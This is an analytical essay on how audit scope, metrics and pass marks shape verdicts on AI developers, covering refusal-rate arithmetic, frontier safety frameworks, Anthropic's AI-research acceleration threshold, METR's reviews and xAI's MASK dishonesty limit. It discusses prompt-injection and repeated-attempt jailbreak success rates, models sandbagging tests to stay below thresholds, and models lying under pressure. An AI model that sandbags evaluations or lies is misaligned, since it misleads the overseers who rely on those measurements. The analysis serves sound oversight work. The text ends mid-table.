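# Who sets the scope, the measure and the pass mark when AI developers are audited

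## How scope, metric and threshold determine an audit result

An audit compares a company's systems or conduct with a standard and reports how closely they match. Outside audits have long been routine in finance, aviation and food safety. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have had few, though that is changing. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary. A company could hire its auditor a month before its standards are in place, and those standards will be the company's own.

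Someone has to set an audit's parameters before the facts can yield a verdict. The scope is the systems, risks, uses and dates that the assessment covers. The metric is the quantity measured and the rule for calculating it. If the metric is a rate, it also has a denominator, such as the number of all cases tested, the number of all systems in use or a baseline rate. The threshold is the value at which a result passes, fails or triggers a further duty. Changing any of these parameters can change the verdict even if the facts stay the same.

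### One test, four figures

In a hypothetical test, a developer wants to know how often its model answers requests it should refuse. Testers pick 100 harmful topics and write 20 wordings of each, and the model answers 60 of the resulting 2,000 prompts. It answers 15 of the 1,500 prompts that consist of a single message in English, and 45 of the other 500, which run over several turns or use other languages. The 60 answers are spread across 40 of the 100 topics. The model passes if its rate is no higher than the pass mark, which could be set at 2% or 5%.

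| Basis | Result | Pass mark 2% | Pass mark 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 60 of 2,000 (3%) | Fail | Pass |
| Single-turn English prompts | 15 of 1,500 (1%) | Pass | Pass |
| All other prompts | 45 of 500 (9%) | Fail | Fail |
| Topics with at least one answer | 40 of 100 (40%) | Fail | Fail |

All four figures are true and come from one log of one model's behaviour. The choice between a 2% and a 5% threshold changes the result only for the figure on all prompts. For the other figures, the result depends on what the company chooses to count. It passes at either threshold if it reports single-turn English prompts and fails at both if it reports topics.

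Reporting only the single-turn English prompts changes the scope, but scope can also change less visibly. The model answered 1% of the single-turn English prompts, which make up three quarters of the set, and 9% of the rest. The 3% is the weighted average of those two rates, so changing the mix of prompts changes the overall rate even if nobody removes a hard one. If the testers added 2,000 more single-turn English prompts and the model again answered 1% of them, it would have answered 80 of 4,000 prompts, or 2%, and would pass at the stricter mark.

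Scope also includes the version of the system that the testers examine. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card (the safety document released with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model will read. In a coding environment, with the model's reasoning mode on, single attempts succeeded 7.03% of the time without safeguards and 2.09% of the time with them. If the pass mark were a success rate below 5%, the system would pass only with safeguards. Which figure is right depends on whether the question concerns the model or the product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe a wider version of the problem, which they call portfolio blindness. A developer runs many models at once, some of them internal tools with broader permissions than the public product, so an accurate,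 favourable finding about the flagship may still be a poor guide to the rest.

The figure for topics uses the same scope but a different metric. A topic counts against the model if any of its 20 wordings gets an answer, so the result rises with the number of wordings. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 3% and K at 20, the chance is 46%, close to the 40% in the example. For the same model, five wordings per topic would give 14% and a hundred would give 95%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that published research has compared these two kinds of rate to draw conclusions about which attack was stronger.

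Real attempts are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong prompt injections got through Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Some targets seem to resist however often the attacker tries, so testers cannot calculate one rate from the other and have to measure both. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gives both for browser tests, as the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of 129 web environments in which at least one of ten attempts did. The rate over many attempts is presumably the relevant one for a determined attacker,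 while the rate per prompt is more useful for estimating how much harmful text a model produces in ordinary use.

A metric also needs a rule for what counts as an answer and a grader, either a person or a second model, to apply it. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems each comply with half of all harmful requests and the grader is right 80% of the time on each system. The measured rates come out at 46% and 60%, because the grader misses more compliance than it wrongly flags for the first system and does the reverse for the second. In the 2,000-prompt test, a grader that overlooked 20 of the 60 answers would report 2%. A grader that caught all 60 but also flagged 2% of the refusals would report just under 5%. Whether a prompt is harmful can also be disputed. When Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activity from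 a published test set, they judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, was borderline for seven and was clearly within the rules for two.

### Frontier safety frameworks

For the most capable models, the developer makes many of these choices in a frontier safety framework, its published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if they reach given levels. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only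 seven commit to drawing out a model's full ability during testing. That seems a serious gap in the other five, since a model that underperforms in tests can stay below a threshold it would otherwise cross.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the core of these documents as "if-then commitments". The developer starts from a threat model, a plausible path from an AI system to severe harm, and works out what abilities the system would need for that harm to occur. These abilities set the capability threshold, the level at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Testers measure the model before the developer adds those safeguards. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds them, analyses the remaining risk and decides whether to proceed. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, is the ability to "significantly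 help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The matching safeguards include classifiers that guard against dangerous use, controls on who may bypass them, and bounties for people who find ways round them.

How much a model appears to help people depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices complete a dangerous task 2% of the time with a search engine, 8% of the time with last year's models and 10% of the time with a new one. The new model multiplies their success rate by 5 compared with the search engine, but by only 1.25 compared with last year's models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises many frameworks for comparing new models with existing AI, because a series of small, apparently acceptable steps can add up to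 an intolerable risk. This criticism does not apply equally to all developers. The policy excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* show that OpenAI measures help to novices with biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021, and that Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI.

A capability threshold marks the point at which a developer must do more, but it doesn't specify how much harm would be too much. A risk threshold does, by setting a level of expected harm, stated as likelihood and severity, above which risk is unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member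 of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The denominator affects how much total harm a limit allows. At the aviation limit, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would have an average of one such failure per century. A fleet ten times the size would average one per decade, even though each flight was just as safe. A limit for AI could be set per request, per user or per year, and the choice would matter for the same reason.

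Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as the more principled tool but do not think anyone can yet estimate AI risk well enough to depend on them. They recommend that a company decide what risk is acceptable, use that to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, agrees that risk is hard to estimate, because historical data is lacking, failures may be unprecedented, and interactions between AI systems and society are difficult to model. But a capability threshold with no stated risk level is hard to criticise or defend, because outsiders cannot tell what it is supposed to achieve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds this weakness at OpenAI, whose framework defines severe harm (thousands of people dead or gravely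 injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) without explicitly linking its capability thresholds to that definition.

Public rules have so far left these decisions largely to developers. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and describe the thresholds they use. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached.

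### Three kinds of outside check

Outside checks differ in how much of the scope, metric and threshold they leave to the company. The narrowest kind, which Brundage and colleagues call verification, only confirms a company's own statement. In the invented test, an auditor would recount the log and confirm that the model answered 15 of 1,500 single-turn English prompts, or 1%. That statement is true, but the auditor could also have confirmed 3% or 40%, and the company chose which figure to put forward.

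A procedural compliance review checks whether the company followed its own steps, without judging whether the result is safe. The reviewer would check that the developer ran the test before release, applied the pass mark in its policy and sent the results to the people the policy names. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish these reviews from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework is good enough for the risks. Anthropic has committed to commissioning a third-party review about once a year that will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such reviews are useful because a company can stop following a policy without anyone deciding to drop it, and Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees did better work when they expected an audit. The reviewer can still choose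 whether to apply the framework as written or first translate it into specific controls, and a loosely worded promise may be easy to keep under one reading and hard under another.

In the most demanding check, an auditor judges substance against a standard that the company did not write. The auditor might, for example, treat a model that gives way on 40% of harmful topics as unfit for release, whatever the developer's own pass mark. Anthropic's plan for external review partly meets this description. Under the policy, reviewers read a nearly complete version of the company's risk report, assess its evidence, reasoning and conclusions, and publish their disagreements. But Anthropic selects the reviewers, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body within its governance structure), and the policy contains a list of topics for them to address rather than an independent standard to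 apply.

ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains that the assurance standard ISAE 3000 uses "criteria" to mean the benchmarks against which a practitioner measures the subject. The practitioner may accept the work only if the report's intended users will have access to those criteria. This helps readers tell different checks apart because they can see what each company passed, but the rule does not require the criteria to be demanding.

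### Why companies set their own parameters

Some of the reasons are good. The people who build a model know where it is weak, which safeguards are running and which tests have become too easy for it. Homewood and colleagues note that the people who carry out a framework have information that nearly everyone else lacks, including the company's own board. An outsider who drew up the 2,000 prompts without that knowledge might fill the list with requests that any recent model refuses.

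The science is also unsettled. Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its public log of policy changes includes an example (Anthropic, 2026). An early version of the policy mentioned a sixfold safety buffer for growth in scale between evaluations, but the evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer, and the company's methods could not predict it with confidence. A regulator that had written the same number into law would have had the same problem and would have found the number harder to remove.

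AI developers have an obvious interest in lenient parameters. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict in which the company that competes on speed and market position also decides when its product is too risky to release, and safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. Koessler and colleagues add that a fixed risk threshold may encourage artificially low risk estimates. These arguments are based on incentives and the record of other industries, not on counts of how often AI developers have acted this way.

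A developer often has both a good reason and a self-interested one for changing its own rules. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It explained that the delay had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That reason is plausible, but the change also meant less frequent testing. In May 2025 the company amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer covered sophisticated insiders; the earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The amendment made the standard easier to meet without any change in actual security. Outsiders can discuss these changes only because Anthropic dates and publishes them.

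Motives are hard to establish from outside, so it is more useful to ask who chose each parameter of an audit, when they chose it, and whether another choice would have changed the result. Timing matters because a developer that adopts a 5% pass mark a year before the test cannot have fitted it to a result of 3%, whereas one that adopts it the week after may have. Any result would change under some threshold, so a fair alternative is one that somebody had a reason to use, such as the previous version of the same policy, a competitor's rule or a regulator's.

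## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company wrote the threshold, reworded it in April and July 2026, and decides for itself whether it has been met. Outsiders can still follow this case more closely than most, because Anthropic logs its changes to the policy. In 2026 it also gave METR, the research organisation that compared the twelve frameworks, access to internal data on how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

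The threshold matters because faster AI research could hasten every other danger in the policy. In principle, it covers automated research in any field where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research, which it considers easier to assess and closer to its models' current strengths.

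### What counts as a doubling

Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two situations. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that the company can "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate, automated research or engineering plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. An increase that comes from extra staff or computing power does not count.

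A footnote illustrates what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, two years of progress happen in one, so the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. An 18-fold gain would be twice the size of a normal year's, but progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast as normal (log 18 ÷ log 9). On an index that rises 15 points for every ninefold gain, a year at double the rate would add 30 points.

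Whether 30 points a year is a doubling depends on the baseline, and the policy has two. One is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research. The other is the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without a significant contribution from AI. Progress must be double both rates, so the higher one determines the threshold. Suppose Anthropic would expect 15 points a year with little contribution from AI, but once sustained 20 points a year for three generations. Progress of 30 points a year is 2.0 times the first baseline but only 1.5 times the second, so the company has not met the threshold of 40 points a year.

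The choice of metric matters even more than the choice of baseline. Version 3.0, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and some readers were unsure whether this meant AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities and called the change a clarification. This was the more natural reading of the earlier wording, but it is also a much harder test to meet.

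Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen its unredacted findings. She starts from the fact that capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms. In the policy's example, if compute still grows threefold a year, an 81-fold gain requires algorithms to improve 27-fold instead of threefold. That is three times the usual rate, because a 27-fold gain equals three successive threefold gains. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

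Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range corresponds to four to nine times as much labour. She raises her estimate to about ten because researchers who move faster use up the easy discoveries sooner. If she is roughly right, researchers would have to become about ten times as productive for Anthropic to meet its threshold, whereas under the other reading, twice as productive would have been enough.

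Anthropic may well have passed that lower bar already. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Neither figure is a good measure of productivity, since more code does not necessarily mean more progress and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. But both figures could be several times too high and still imply a doubling.

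### Changes to the policy

Under the July revision, AI progress that is steady or slowing does not meet the threshold, even if it would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasoned that AI would then only be offsetting a slowdown, and there might be no reason to expect acceleration. This fits the threshold's stated purpose of detecting the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve their successors at a growing pace. But the timing was awkward, because the revision took effect a week before 15 July, the cut-off date for the company's next risk report. The change probably didn't decide that report's finding, because Anthropic's measured progress was speeding up at the time, but outsiders would need a figure for each baseline to be sure.

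An earlier change removed a lower threshold. From March 2025 the policy had two thresholds for AI research, the lower for automating entry-level research work and the higher for dramatically accelerating progress. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced its finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower one, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold. Anthropic supplemented its negative finding with a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk, published the day it announced the finding. It had already promised such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

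Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of a security standard shortly before that standard first applied. The standard is part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The amendment took effect on 14 May 2025, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the first models with ASL-3 safeguards to the same month. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a widely shared way around the safeguards than from theft. It added that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more persuasive a year earlier, before the company had to meet the standard.

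The February 2026 rewrite also loosened the link between thresholds and safeguards. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The current policy separates the company's plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Its main reason is that if a careful developer paused while careless ones carried on, they would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

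Anthropic has practical reasons too. It found lists of required controls too rigid, and it argues that tests chosen in advance can miss new risks or trigger alarms too early, so it now expects developers to make a strong argument for safety. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as strong, and says that third parties would ideally judge. In the meantime, the looser wording makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company has broken its policy.

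### What depends on the finding

Meeting the threshold mainly triggers a set of company plans. Anthropic says it will run ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, and systematically assess how its models behave. It also plans to make its internal testers better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Meeting the threshold does not in itself require Anthropic to pause development, although the company has promised to delay in some scenarios that depend on what competitors do.

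The finding also affects who checks the company's work. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and aims to have outsiders review it, but a full external review is mandatory only if two conditions hold. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the research threshold. It must also be "significantly redacted", enough that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agreed with its conclusions.

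A review makes sense when readers cannot check the evidence themselves. But under these rules, a report could hide most of its evidence and still not need a review if Anthropic had concluded that the models were below the threshold. The second condition, significant redaction, depends less on management, because it is met if the chief executive, the responsible scaling officer (who oversees the policy), the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that the report is significantly redacted.

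Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to bypass both conditions by requesting an external review of all or part of any risk report. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the policy advises against using organisations that depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees are meant to be financially disinterested and can generally elect and remove a majority of the board.

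The Trust is more independent than management, but it is still part of the company's structure. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Its role in setting the threshold is also limited. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose policy changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

The annual procedural compliance review would not fill this gap. A reviewer could check that Anthropic published its risk reports on time, disclosed that it had made redactions and obtained the Trust's approval for external reviewers. The review would not cover questions of substance, such as whether the company chose the right baseline or was right to treat a figure just below two as a pass.

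### The August risk report

In May, before Anthropic's August report came out, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the risk from automated research. METR thought a survey of how staff used the company's models provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought the argument left out the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it. In an updated version of the review, METR noted that the February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

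Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the revised threshold. By then the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show further improvement, so more depended on estimates of the pace of progress. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the report as keeping its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction.

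In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into the company's production systems. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

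METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. "Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately described the central estimate but did not show how close it was to 2.

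METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models on 15 July were low, but concludes that the company had plausibly crossed its threshold by then. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that it had not. Anthropic's public finding that it had not crossed the threshold may therefore well have been correct, but METR objected to how confident it sounded.

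In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed that for eleven months it had failed to run its biological-weapons classifiers on a large body of contractors' conversations. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose.

### What METR could see and publish

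METR carried out several reviews for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, on quite different terms. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. It also ran a few tests over ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

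In October, METR reviewed a different part of the August report, on AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication review. If a company does veto a review, however, the public may never learn it existed.

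The November assessment of research acceleration was much more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

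Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected, according to Brinsa. METR worked from the company's records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It kept control of its methods and conclusions.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the result, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The findings largely did depend on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

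### METR's estimate

Most of the METR team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

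That interval reflects uncertainty in each model's score, but not in the choice of models or method, which also affected the estimate. The published figures include these:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 |
| Index before the latest internal models were available | About 1.7 |
| Index in METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
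| Index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The figure of 1.7 comes from an earlier Anthropic system card. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says it rose to 1.9 because newer internal models were added. In his view, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then returned to its old rate of progress. The internal models make that hard to believe. An outside auditor limited to released products would have had weaker evidence of acceleration.

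The range from 1.1 to 2.9 mostly reflects different assumptions about the difficulty of benchmark tasks. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the data provide little basis for choosing between those that put Anthropic above the threshold and those that put it below.

METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The policy refers to progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" without naming an index or stating whether to count only Anthropic's models. If it meant the whole industry, the figure for all developers, 1.4, would be more relevant, and it is well short of a doubling.

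METR's baseline also differs from the policy's. METR used the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy requires double the fastest extended pace without significant help from AI, and also double the pace Anthropic would expect without such help. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR warned that Anthropic's comparatively slow growth in earlier years could have raised the estimate. If Anthropic's fastest three generations had been, say, 20% faster than METR's baseline, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

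The ratio could also be too low. If AI was already helping researchers in 2025, progress without it would have been slower than METR's baseline. Anthropic was fairly confident in August that the speed-up in 2025 had come from other causes, so this error may be small.

Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her summary compares the year to October 2026 with the twelve months before it, a baseline that is shorter than METR's and not necessarily the fastest period. The published figures do not establish her conclusion, though it could still be right, since METR's overall judgement rested partly on redacted evidence.

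The policy also requires a judgement about causes. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it had no decisive evidence and Anthropic's staff disagreed. This part of the test is easier to pass than the doubling, because the policy requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be plausible. An 80% share would clearly be enough, and a much smaller share presumably would be too.

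### The case for redaction

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a post that the Associated Press reported and Brinsa quotes, he acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

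The second of those reasons is partly about safety. If Anthropic has found effective ways to speed up research with AI, publishing them could accelerate the whole industry, which is the outcome the threshold is meant to warn about. But the same reason would justify withholding almost any good evidence on whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because more convincing evidence of acceleration might also be more useful to a competitor. McCandlish is also one of the people who can decide whether a risk report is significantly redacted, and so whether it might need an external review.

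METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them acceptable in exchange for the assessment, and gave Anthropic credit for allowing it. He wants Congress to subpoena the full version. That would address much of the concern about competitors, since legislators could read the evidence without publishing it.

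### The November declaration

Anthropic changed its public position within about two weeks, in documents for its stock market listing. Zinner compares three versions. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold.

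The company based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The determination does not contradict that assessment, because it concerns the company's rate of progress rather than a single model.

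The words "or expect" in Anthropic's own policy therefore led to an earlier warning in this instance. If the policy had counted only observed progress, the company might still have been below the threshold in November. There is a good argument for counting expected progress too. Benchmark scores measure models that researchers have already built, so a developer that waits for them to confirm a doubling will act late.

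However, outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it, and Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment, including forecasts for future models. Zinner points out that the filing also does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them, or when.

Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has since announced an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wholly inadequate to the danger. The wait would delay such research only briefly, though it might give staff some time to study a new model before using it to help build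 the next one.

It is unclear whether external review is now mandatory. The policy requires it for significantly redacted reports that cover a highly capable model, and a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold. In November the company declared the threshold met without naming any model that had crossed it. Read literally, the rule might not apply to the next risk report, and a review would be voluntary unless the Trust requested one. A broader reading is also reasonable, because Anthropic's plans for this threshold include reports "subject to external review". Under the policy, the responsible scaling officer makes such judgement calls.

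## xAI's numerical pass marks and other developers' unquantified ones

Anthropic's research threshold requires a doubling but doesn't specify an index for measuring it. xAI, which develops the Grok models and now also trades as SpaceXAI, was more specific for a time. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 (xAI, 2025) set a score on a public test that xAI's models had to stay below. This made it fairly easy to tell whether a model had passed, but it was much less clear what a pass meant.

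### Two limits and their revisions

The framework covered two kinds of risk and set a numerical limit for each. For loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct an AI system or shut it down, xAI's criterion for deployment was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a benchmark of whether models lie under pressure. For malicious use, it was "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". The queries came from an internal set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI had written with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. xAI planned to add limits on other benchmarks. It also allowed for exceptions, because the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified using a particular benchmark.

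In February, xAI (2025) issued a draft meant only for models it had not yet begun to develop, and promised an update within three months. The update took six months, but xAI applied it to Grok 4, which was already on sale.

xAI's revision of December 2025 kept both limits word for word. To comply with California's Senate Bill 53, however, xAI adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The August version had focused on events with more than 100 deaths. The state had therefore tightened one of xAI's parameters while leaving the pass marks to the company.

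Both numerical limits lasted a little over ten months. xAI removed them, along with any mention of MASK, in its June 2026 revision. It now commits to releasing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable with a margin of safety, and the decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The document refers to risk tiers and thresholds but gives no figures for them.

### How MASK counts lies

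*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to separate honesty from accuracy. A model is inaccurate but honest if it states a falsehood that it believes. It lies if it contradicts its own belief and intends the listener to accept the false statement. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, so a developer cannot expect scale alone to improve its model's honesty score.

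Testers first put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer. In a separate conversation, they ask it neutrally what it believes, and then they compare the two replies. For example, the model might play a sales assistant for a drug manufacturer, and a customer might ask whether a drug is safe for the liver. If the model later acknowledges, when asked neutrally, that the drug can damage the liver, then answering "yes" was a lie, "no" was honest, and "please ask your doctor" was evasive.

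*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in the benchmark. Some prompts ask the model to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods or stand by something false it wrote earlier. The full benchmark has more than 1,500 examples, but xAI's model cards (its safety documents for each release) mention 1,000, presumably the public part.

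xAI divides the number of lies by the number of all questions. Suppose 1,000 prompts bring 450 lies, 350 evasions and 200 honest answers. Lies make up 45% of all prompts, so the model passes. But the model committed itself to a claim in only 650 cases and lied in 69% of them, so it would fail if xAI left out the evasions. xAI also defines an honesty score as one minus the lie rate. This model would score 55% for honesty although it told the truth on only 20% of the prompts.

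xAI's denominator is defensible because the rate shows how often a person who asks such questions would hear a lie, and an evasive answer is usually better than a false one. But the rate can fall without the model becoming more truthful. If training turned 100 of the 450 lies into evasions, the rate would drop to 35% with no increase in honest answers. A model with unstable beliefs also gets a lower rate, because xAI counts a lie only if the model contradicts a belief it holds consistently.

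### Grok models against the limit

xAI's model cards report these rates:

| Date of card | Model | Dishonesty rate | Below 50%? |
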